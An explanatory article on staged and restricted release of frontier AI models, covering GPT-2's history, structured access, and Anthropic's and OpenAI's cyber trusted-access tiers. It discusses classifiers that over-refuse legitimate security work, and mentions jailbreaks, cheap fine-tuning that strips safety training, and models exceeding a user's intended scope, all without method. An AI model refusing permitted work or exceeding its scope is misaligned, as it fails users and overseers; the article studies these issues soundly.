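# Staged Release of Frontier AI Models: Restricted Access First or Open Deployment

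## What staged release is and where it came from

Staged release is the practice of making an AI model available in steps, starting with a few approved users and widening towards the public. Its most prominent case began on 7 April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to offer it to the public. Mythos Preview is a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), access went to eleven partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, all for defensive use. The model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic feared what attackers would do with the same ability. In the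 system card, the technical document published with the model, Anthropic stressed that the decision did not follow from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks.

### From internal use to open weights

A developer that has trained a model can keep it in-house, give it away, or choose something in between. Companies mostly choose one of four options.

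| Release option | Who can use the model | What the developer can see | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | All use | Yes |
| Restricted release | Users whom the developer or a government has approved | Requests, outputs and who is behind them | Yes, user by user, if the developer hosts the model |
| General release | Anyone who signs up | Requests and outputs, but less about who sends them | Yes, for one account or for everyone |
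| Open-weight release | Anyone who downloads the model and has the hardware | Nothing that happens on other people's machines | No |

Internal use can be considered a form of release, because a capable model can do damage inside the company that built it. Anthropic let its staff use an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. Before giving them access, it set aside 24 hours to check whether the model might harm the company's own systems.

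Restricted and general releases usually use the same infrastructure. The model runs on the developer's or a cloud partner's servers, and users reach it through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's own software send requests. Every request passes through those servers, so the developer can log it, run a classifier over it (a smaller automated system that blocks what it classifies as dangerous) and close the account that sent it. The trade publication VKTR reported that Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to catch jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model past its safeguards) that unfold over several requests. Developers can still miss harmful use in the traffic they see. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that users can split a harmful task into steps that each look innocent.

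A developer can withdraw a model only while it holds the sole copy. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability AI first offered it as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer. A site such as Hugging Face, where developers publish models, can take a file down, but it can't delete the copies people have already made. Users can also remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further, until it stops refusing harmful requests. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who used fine-tuning to undo the safety training of Meta's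 Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Hardware still limits use. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculated that running Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B locally takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 in total. Smaller models run on a single chip, and people without chips can rent them.

### Two meanings of "open deployment"

People who call for open deployment may want general release, where anyone can sign up to use a model, or open-weight release, where anyone can own a copy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described as generally available, is open only in the first sense. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, so anyone can download and change it.

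Arguments about one meaning do not apply to the other. A company that regrets a release can tighten the safeguards or switch the model off if it kept the weights, but it can do nothing about copies of weights it has published. A hospital that wants to keep patient records off other people's servers gains nothing from general release but may gain a lot from weights it can run itself.

The term "open source" adds to the confusion. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that most supposedly open models come without their training data or full code, so outsiders can alter them but cannot rebuild them. Licences are a weak substitute for control. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but its models were allegedly used in Chinese military work.

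### What a developer can stage

A developer can stage a release by time, user, capability or safeguard, and most releases combine these. Anthropic staged Mythos Preview by user, giving one model to a small group. Staging by capability means releasing a weaker version first. Staging by safeguard means giving different users the same model with different restrictions. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of defenders. Such a pair is a split release. OpenAI combined several of these methods when it limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security workers. Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* (2026) described that model as a version of OpenAI's flagship, fine-tuned for security work and with fewer guardrails.

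All of them require an interval between steps. Solaiman found no standard length for this interval, and thought that serious research into a model's social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years.

These four measures fail in different ways, so it helps to distinguish them. Limits on who can use a model are only as good as the vetting. A weaker model is also less useful to defenders, a good jailbreak gets past safeguards, and a delay helps only if someone uses the extra time.

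### GPT-2, the first test

The practice goes back to 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote coherent paragraphs of text. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, and spam and phishing. OpenAI withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and published a version with 124 million. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI published the weights each time, so it could delay a release but not reverse it.

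In the meantime OpenAI shared the larger versions with four research groups under a legal agreement. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. OpenAI reported in November that the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. It treated the small final increase as a reason to publish the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned the model on extremist writing and used it to generate propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector in real use would need 99.9% or better.

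Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI monitored public forums and saw people discuss misuse without writing any code for it. They conceded that this method would miss a government or a sophisticated criminal group.

The delay did not keep the technology scarce either. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University, with no earlier experience in language modelling, rebuilt the full-size model for about $50,000 of computing and published it. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2* that delaying release works only if replication is hard, and that large models were also the best tool for detecting machine-written text. OpenAI had acknowledged in its February post that some researchers could reproduce the work, and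 claimed only that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first.

Critics attacked the decision from several sides. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had shown the full model to journalists but not to academics, and had published a list of worries instead of a risk assessment. It also rejected OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure", a computer security term for keeping a flaw quiet until the software's maker has fixed it. Fake news has no maker who could issue a fix, and OpenAI had set no date for publishing.

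Hugh Zhang, in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. He argued that society has to restrict destructive technologies, but that deceptive ones lose most of their power once everybody knows about them, so secrecy is the wrong remedy. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, also in The Gradient, defended OpenAI, arguing that fake media had never been easier to make and that people had never depended more on social media for the truth.

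Some reactions were mixed. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that the staging did little good for a model so easy to copy, but might set a precedent. That seems about right. The nine months without visible misuse are equally consistent with the delay having worked and the model never having been very dangerous.

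### Structured access and the release gradient

OpenAI had published GPT-2's weights, but it withheld those of its successor, GPT-3, and let approved users reach the model through an API. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, built a general theory on this example. A trained model is both information (a file that people can copy) and a tool (something people can use), and he argued that developers debating what to publish were treating it only as information. Publishing partial information about a dual-use technology doesn't make it safe, he argued, because users learn either too little to do anything with it or enough to do whatever they like. He pointed to DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive, though users could find substitute code online.

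Structured access means letting people use a model without giving them a copy of it. Use controls govern who may use the model, for what purposes, and which requests it will serve. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting round those limits by altering the model or building their own. Hosting the model in the cloud suits both kinds of control, because users never hold a copy and the developer can revoke a capability that turns out to be harmful. Shevlane acknowledged that structured access could concentrate power in technology companies, but said that governments or other outside bodies could make the decisions about access.

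Solaiman, who had led the GPT-2 report at OpenAI before moving to Hugging Face, arranged the release options along a gradient with six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Staging fits this list a little awkwardly because it describes movement along the gradient more than a position on it. More open releases are easier for outsiders to study and harder for the developer to control, while more closed ones let a few rich companies decide what everyone else gets. She surveyed releases from 2018 to 2022 and found that large companies had become more closed since GPT-2, while the most open models came from smaller groups founded on openness.

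By then, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, had proposed a neutral "staged release board" to pick the early users. Auditors chosen by the developer might fear losing access if they published unflattering findings.

The advice became firmer in 2023, when *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) accepted that open-sourcing had done more good than harm so far, but argued that some models likely to appear soon would be too risky to open-source, at least at first. Open-sourcing ordinary software, the paper argued, helps defenders more than attackers, because many people look for bugs and the fixes are usually simple. Open-sourcing a powerful model probably helps attackers more, because they can strip out the safeguards, flaws in a model are slow to study and hard to fix, and nobody can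 make the owners of existing copies install an improved version. The paper recommended risk assessments that allow for fine-tuning by users, staged release as one alternative to open-sourcing, and government oversight where the stakes are high enough.

### The life of a software flaw

Nearly all of this thinking was about models in general, but the main issue in the 2026 releases is one skill. That skill is easier to understand by following a software flaw from discovery to repair.

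A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone make it do something its developers didn't intend. For instance, a program might set aside memory for a short message but fail to check the length of what arrives, so a long message overwrites something important. People find such mistakes by reading code or by bombarding a program with inputs and watching for crashes, but neither method is thorough. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that Anthropic says automated tests had hit five million times.

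To attack a system through a flaw, someone has to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to crash a machine, steal data or take control. This often means linking several flaws together. Mythos Preview did this in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, and went from an ordinary user's rights to complete control of the machine. Stanislav Fort, who runs the security firm Aisle, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that restricting a model makes more sense if the worry is exploits than if it is bug-finding.

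A software flaw is a zero-day vulnerability, with no fix available, until the software's maker learns of it. A well-meaning finder reports the flaw privately to the maker, keeps the details quiet while the maker prepares a patch (a corrected piece of the program), and publishes them afterwards. For flaws still awaiting a patch, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint that lets the company later prove what it knew without disclosing the details beforehand.

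The patch protects nobody until users install it. It can also help attackers, who compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Writing an exploit from that comparison used to take skilled labour, which gave slow updaters some protection. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that in a test by Anthropic, Mythos needed 31 minutes to write one for a Windows kernel flaw that was already public. The result covers only one flaw, but it suggests that slow updaters now have little of that protection.

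Attackers and defenders do the same work for much of this sequence. Both search for the mistake, and defenders often write an exploit too, to prove that the flaw is real and needs an urgent fix. Their work differs only afterwards, when the defender reports the flaw and the attacker uses it to break in. This is what dual use means here, and it complicates safeguards because a request to find the bug in a piece of code reads the same whoever sends it. Shevlane added that dual use also exists at another level, since people can modify a system built purely for good purposes so that it serves bad ones.

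The comparison between staged release and security disclosure, which EFF rejected in 2019, fits much better now. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told Axios that the argument over staggering model releases is the same one his field has had for decades over disclosing flaws. Software makers can fix a flaw, and unlike a fake news story, an exploit works just as well on people who have heard of it. Delaying a model's release therefore gives them time to write patches, but the owner of each machine still has to install them.

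## How companies control who can use a model

A company that restricts a model has to choose who can use it, decide what they may do with it, and detect misuse. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both built standing trusted-access programmes, which check who users are and what work they do, then relax a model's safeguards for them. OpenAI started with identity checks that individuals could complete online. Anthropic first gave a small group access to its strongest model, then opened applications for that class of model six months later.

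### Project Glasswing's terms

Project Glasswing, the scheme that gave defenders Claude Mythos Preview in April, had 12 launch partners, including Anthropic. Besides the four already named, the others were Amazon Web Services, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Most of the partners make software, chips or security products that many other organisations depend on, so one repair in their code can protect all of those customers. The roughly 40 other organisations in the scheme could scan their own software and open-source software. Anthropic expected members to look for flaws in code, test compiled programs without seeing the source, and carry out penetration tests, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points.

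Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, or roughly $2 million per organisation if split evenly among about 50. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 for every million tokens (words or pieces of words) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices of $8 and $40 for the newest model in the line, about a third of the April prices.

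Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security: $2.5 million to two projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Members agreed to tell one another what they learned, as far as they could, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days.

Anthropic wanted to give ordinary users models of that strength once it had safeguards that could catch the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try those safeguards on a weaker model first. It also suggested that an independent body might one day run such projects. Choosing members one at a time was workable for 50 organisations but would be very slow for every hospital, utility and software project with something to defend.

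### One model in two versions

Anthropic split the release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June to reach more people. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the safeguards on the public version.

Classifiers check each request to Fable 5 and the model's reply. If they detect a potentially harmful cybersecurity task, they stop Fable 5 from answering and pass the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. The user sees a notice of the switch. A user flagged by mistake therefore usually gets a weaker answer instead of none, although Opus 4.8 had its own cyber safeguards and could also refuse.

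Besides using classifiers, Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests and analyses past traffic for patterns of misuse. In Anthropic's launch tests, Fable 5 made no progress on cyberattack tasks with its classifiers running, but nobody in those tests was trying to evade the classifiers.

The launch classifiers also covered biology, chemistry and distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers. Anthropic lifts safeguards one field at a time. It removed the cyber safeguards for cyber defenders using Mythos 5, and planned a separate programme that would remove the biology safeguards for biologists but keep the cyber ones.

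This design lets the company train one model instead of two, move a customer between versions by changing account permissions, and tighten the public version's safeguards quickly. When researchers at Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic had a new classifier ready in about two weeks. The drawback is that the public version still has the dangerous abilities, and only the safeguards prevent subscribers from using them, so Anthropic made the safeguards very cautious.

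### The safety margin and its cost

Security requests range from clearly harmless to clearly dangerous. Anthropic considers a request to build a chain of exploits clearly dangerous, and a request to find vulnerabilities ambiguous, because defenders and attackers both look for them. Fable 5's classifiers block both kinds of request. They also block requests that are probably harmless but carry a small chance of harm, which Anthropic calls the safety margin, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through.

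The margin allows for the classifier's mistakes. It also limits the damage from jailbreaks, many of which unlock only one narrow behaviour. With a wide margin, a user who gets slightly past the line gets answers only to requests that were probably harmless. A stronger jailbreak can still unlock one harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of them, makes the margin irrelevant. At the end of June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but it thought no model could probably be made completely resistant to jailbreaks.

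Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than for any earlier model, and said this would frustrate people with legitimate work. The classifier it added in June blocked more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon had reported, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many cyber defenders were running into high refusal rates across frontier models.

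When harmful sessions are rare, most flags can be false alarms even if the classifiers catch every harmful session. Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to the older model, so the safeguards intervened in up to 50,000 of every 1,000,000 sessions. Nobody has published the number of harmful sessions, but if there were 100 among 50,000 flagged sessions, the other 49,900 flags, or 99.8%, would be false alarms.

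Even if a better classifier flagged a tenth as many sessions and still caught all 100 harmful ones, 4,900 of its 5,000 flags, or 98%, would be false. Harmful use is so rare in this example that even with a small error rate among harmless sessions, false flags outnumber correct ones.

Identity checks can also reduce false alarms. Suppose 20,000 of the false alarms come from security professionals. If the company verified all these users and stopped flagging their work, those false alarms would no longer occur.

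| Case | Flagged sessions | Harmful | False alarms | False alarms as a share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch rate, at its 5% ceiling | 50,000 | 100 | 49,900 | 99.8% |
| A classifier with a tenth as many flags | 5,000 | 100 | 4,900 | 98.0% |
| Launch rate, with verified professionals exempt | 30,000 | 100 | 29,900 | 99.7% |

Verifying users removes 20,000 interruptions, two-fifths of the total, for people whose work protects others, though it hardly changes the share of flags that are false. The company can do this without loosening the rules for unverified users. If it loosened them for everyone, some of the 100 harmful sessions would probably get through.

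The example is simplified. The 5% is an upper limit and includes flags for biology, chemistry and distillation, and Anthropic chose to accept many of the "false" alarms. A scheme for security professionals also does not help students, hobbyists and ordinary programmers who trigger the classifier while debugging.

The checks work because they supply information that the request lacks. The request "find vulnerabilities in my code", an example from OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), does not show who is asking or why. A passport, an employer and a record of published security work make a harmless purpose much more likely. The checks also make a verified account worth stealing, so both companies set conditions on logins and devices.

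### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's scheme began much smaller than it is now. In July it had one level and covered only the Opus and Sonnet models, which sit below the Mythos class. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divided blocked work into two categories. "Prohibited use" covered work with almost no defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware or copying out large amounts of other people's data, and stayed blocked even for approved users. "High risk dual use" covered exploiting vulnerabilities and building offensive tools, which approved users could do. Anthropic admitted that it would sometimes turn down qualified applicants.

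On 6 October Anthropic replaced this with three tiers and added the Mythos models. The table gives the terms as of December 2026, from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). A red team is a group that plays the attacker to test an organisation's defences.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, ranking and validating flaws | Authorised penetration testing, imitating real attackers, developing exploits and offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
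| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Main evidence | Identity or business details, description of the work | Proof of an established testing team or firm | Proof of authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
| Security conditions | Multi-factor login, API keys replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, limits on outbound network traffic, background checks | Red Team conditions, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
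| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present | None |

All three tiers include the same models, up to Mythos 5.2, but differ in how far Anthropic relaxes the safeguards. Unlike in April, an independent researcher with a paid subscription and a passport can apply for a later Mythos model and may get an answer in two days, though the safeguards on that account will be tighter than on a Glasswing member's. Glasswing members move to the Specialized tier without a new review for current models.

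An individual applying for access shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Red Team Access requires much more. A company with its own red team needs proof of a serious security programme, such as a recognised security certificate or a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws) that has run for at least a year. It also names the team's leader, confirms that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and offers professional certificates, public research or a redacted test report as proof of skill.

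A testing firm can qualify with a single credential, such as a recognised accreditation or recent credit for a flaw in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A small firm without one can qualify if it has been registered for a year, has two certified testers, publishes information about its services and can show one redacted piece of recent work. Most of these requirements favour people with an established career.

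Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the Specialized tier. The tier is meant for teams that test flight systems, power grids and the networks banks use to pay one another. Running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify, and Anthropic tells most such operators to apply for Defense Access instead.

**Security conditions.** Anthropic asks organisations to attest to these controls, so it relies partly on their word. Its console, the control panel for business customers, enforces a few of them. Administrators count towards the limits of 75 and 25 users. If an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back under the limit.

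Anthropic's rules on API keys, the passwords that software uses to reach the model, are less consistent. The application checklist for the two higher tiers calls for customers to replace their keys at least every seven days, but the set-up instructions for the same tiers require them to turn keys off. For Defense Access, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys on 15 December and require a login that resists phishing.

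**Data retention.** Members have to let Anthropic keep their data so it can look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally with no retention. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service does not yet support human review of automated safety flags, so only organisations with an exemption can use the programme there. Anthropic is also preparing a system that would let eligible customers hold the data in cloud storage they control.

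No access tier permits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference, or any request whose stated purpose is malicious. Approval covers the member's own code, products and systems, plus independent bug hunting. A security firm that wants to use the model on a client's systems needs separate approval for each service it sells.

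Under the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic may reject an applicant if it cannot confirm who they are, judges that their work is not defensive, or worries that someone could divert the access or a government could compel it. It is more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These decisions rest more on judgement than on fixed thresholds, and Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days and keeps any lower tier of access already granted.

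### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February, two months before Glasswing. Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer interruptions on security work, and a smaller invited group could ask for more permissive models. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits for defensive work.

A week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI said it was expanding its access scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It added tiers, the highest of which gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that could examine compiled software for flaws without the source code. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this approach with Anthropic's more restrictive rollout.

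OpenAI presented the difference as one of principle. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company said it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred objective criteria, such as identity verification, that it could automate over time. Such criteria work well for confirming who someone is but less well for deciding whether that person can be trusted with a model that writes exploits, and OpenAI has kept its most permissive models behind a closer review.

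OpenAI next released GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May, as a preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explained that the company had trained the model mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to beat the ordinary GPT-5.5 on every security test. A fuller version followed in June. OpenAI reported that it scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5. The small gap suggests that approved users still gained more from fewer refusals than from greater skill.

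In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers under the name Daybreak, which it also uses for its wider set of security products. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders its general models with looser safeguards, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, beginning with GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measures what each tier unlocks by counting how many advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or building a chain of exploits, the models completed.

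| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary account | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference on this test, even though OpenAI says that it removes the guardrails around the model. A model is also trained to refuse some requests, and it still does so when the company switches off the outer filters. To remove those refusals, OpenAI trained a separate model. The result means that a professional penetration tester would get little from Blue. It may still be useful for analysing malware or checking a patch, because the test, which is OpenAI's own, contains only the hardest kind of request.

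GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses less than the general model it was built on, but it did worse on another of OpenAI's tests, which involved finding flaws and writing them up. OpenAI thought this was because the Cyber model's reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

OpenAI also used the programme to stage the release of its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of Daybreak organisations received the model on 3 September, and paying customers were due to follow within days. OpenAI restricted the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

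GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that OpenAI would first release it to a small number of approved customers because it could supercharge cyberattacks if misused. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the model to stay within the scope researchers set. Vetting can keep out malicious users, but it doesn't stop a model from going further than an honest user intended. OpenAI had raised this risk in August, when it advised Daybreak customers to run such models in isolated environments and have an automatic reviewer check risky actions before they took effect.

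By late November, the rules depended on the model as well as the tier. According to OpenAI's help page on Daybreak, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, Blue users get the same safeguards as the public, and only Red loosens them. GPT-6 Cyber requires both Red and a further approval. Individuals can apply for Blue but no longer for Red. In August, OpenAI had described Red as open to approved individuals too.

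An individual researcher can now get relaxed safeguards on Anthropic's newest Mythos model but not on OpenAI's newest Astra, which in one respect reverses the contrast in April. The companies' tiers don't match exactly, though, and Anthropic warns that approved users will still have some requests wrongly blocked.

OpenAI's other conditions look much like Anthropic's. The company checks identity, monitors use and asks for legal attestations, and since 1 September it has required individual members to log in with a hardware security key. Customers who buy a contract may still be refused access, and approval does not exempt them from data retention. Daybreak stays off until an administrator enables it, and in OpenAI's Codex app the user also has to switch it on for the request. Organisations can reach GPT-6 Cyber through the API only from approved network addresses.

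### Sharing the results but not the model

Both companies also let people benefit from a restricted model without using it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Someone who only receives a patch or a security alert has far less opportunity to misuse the model.

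Since August, Anthropic's business customers have been able to run Mythos 5 through Claude Security, a product that scans a company's own code. It lists flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes, and a person has to approve each patch. Customers cannot ask Mythos 5 for an exploit. Engineers who want to work on a fix interactively use whatever model their account already includes.

Other security firms can apply to Anthropic to build similar products. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, in which a firm's staff use the model and give the client only the finished work, and for defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts. OpenAI opened a comparable route in June. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that OpenAI's partner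 programme let vetted security vendors use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in what they sell.

Access through a security product may be the most practical route for a small hospital or water company, which is more likely to buy such a product than to employ a red team. But the customer gets only the features the designer thought to include. For example, a product might provide a useful list of suspected flaws, but an engineer often also needs to know which of them an attacker could exploit.

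### One request at each level

Suppose an engineer reads about a newly published flaw in a web framework her company uses. She wants to confirm that the flaw is exploitable before she takes the website down for repairs. In its May announcement, OpenAI demonstrated a nearly identical case using a real vulnerability in React Server Components, a widely used tool for building websites.

When the request for a working exploit came from an ordinary account, the response was either a warning with an invitation to apply for trusted access, or a partial refusal. In the partial refusal, GPT-5.5 declined to write the exploit but offered to make a tool that checks which version of the software is running, along with rules for spotting an attack in the logs. The engineer could use the tool to confirm that she has the vulnerable version, but not to find out whether the flaw works against her set-up.

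For a user with trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote a deliberately vulnerable test server, an exploit for it and instructions for running both. She could then watch the attack succeed on her own machine and check that the patch stopped it. When next asked to run the exploit against a live website, the model declined and went back to safer checks.

GPT-5.5-Cyber accepted the live request. It wrote a program to probe the site, try the exploit and record the results. It then tested the program on a practice server, where it took control and read system details. OpenAI said that even at this level it still blocked the theft of credentials, the deployment of malware and attacks on other people's systems.

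Under the current names, Blue covers validating patches and triaging flaws, and the live test falls under Red. The engineer's choice of model also matters, because her Blue approval would have no effect on GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic has not published a similar demonstration, but its tier descriptions suggest how it would handle the request. Users with ordinary accounts can find flaws in their own code and patch known ones, but the classifiers may interrupt them if they try to validate an exploit. Defense Access covers validating vulnerabilities, so with it she could probably confirm the flaw on a test copy. She would need Red Team Access to develop a full exploit and use it against the company's live website. If the target were a power grid's control system, she would need Specialized Access. If the target belonged to a client, her firm would also need approval for external use.

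The boundary between Defense and Red Team is hard to draw because people usually validate a flaw by writing at least a small exploit. Anthropic tells members to expect some refusals of permitted work while it refines the safeguards.

When a company approves an engineer to use a model, it establishes who she is, but not whether she has permission to attack a particular live website on a particular day. Anthropic has in-house red teams confirm that someone with authority approves each test, and OpenAI has its users promise to stay within what they are authorised to do. OpenAI said in May that wider access would depend on greater confidence about which systems people were targeting and whether they had permission.

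## The case for giving defenders access first

The companies that restrict their models defend the practice as differential access, which means giving defenders earlier or fuller use of a capability than likely attackers get. They disagree about how many defenders to include. Anthropic started Project Glasswing with about 50 organisations and hoped to give defenders "a durable advantage". In the same month, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) called for "controlled acceleration", which meant getting strong models to trusted defenders of every size as fast as safeguards allow. OpenAI opposed unrestricted release but also thought it was a mistake to limit such models to a handful of partners, because attackers would not wait.

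Both companies rely on much the same argument:

1. Other developers, and eventually attackers, will get these abilities whatever one company does.
2. Defenders can use the abilities now to find flaws and remove them.
3. A flaw that defenders have removed is useless to anyone who gets a strong model later.
4. A company can widen a restricted release whenever it likes, but it can't recall weights it has published.
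5. While access is restricted, the company can build the safeguards that a wider release needs.

The claims about spread and repair are reasons not to withhold a model entirely, while those about recall and safeguards are reasons not to release it to everyone at once.

### Capabilities spread, but repairs last

OpenAI expects advanced cyber abilities to become available worldwide because techniques spread, competitors adapt and open-source alternatives keep improving. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman offers some evidence in *The Defender's Window*, reporting that since OpenAI began reserving its own cyber-capable models for trusted defenders, several companies have published open-weight models with cyber abilities only a few months behind the frontier. Theft could spread a model even faster, and OpenAI considers protecting the weights from outsiders one of its most important safety controls.

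If a model's abilities will spread anyway, keeping it entirely in-house only delays the problem. Attackers eventually get something similar, and defenders face them without practice. Policy researchers who developed the idea of differential access call this gap an "offensive overhang".

OpenAI also points out that criminals can do real harm with mid-tier models. This makes defence more urgent, but it also means that restricting the best model does nothing to prevent attacks that use a weaker one. Early access to a frontier model also does little for a company that hasn't installed last year's security patches.

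Good evidence supports the claim that defenders can find flaws. Serious flaws used to survive for decades because few people had the skill to find them. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic reported the flaw and the maintainers fixed it.

Brockman gives a more everyday example. He asked an OpenAI model to check his personal website, and in about 15 minutes it found 13 problems, including settings that could have let someone forge emails from him. It then fixed them in about an hour. But the site was very simple, and he could approve every change himself. The model he used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also available to everyone at the time, so his example supports general release at least as well as it supports restricted access.

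The case for a short lead is that a corrected line of code stays corrected after attackers catch up. But the lead helps only if defenders fix the flaws that attackers would have found. If a program has thousands of flaws and defenders fix a hundred, an attacker with a similar model may find others. The argument therefore depends on a large overlap between the flaws each side finds. Two models of similar strength would probably find many of the same ones, since both would tend to find the easy ones first.

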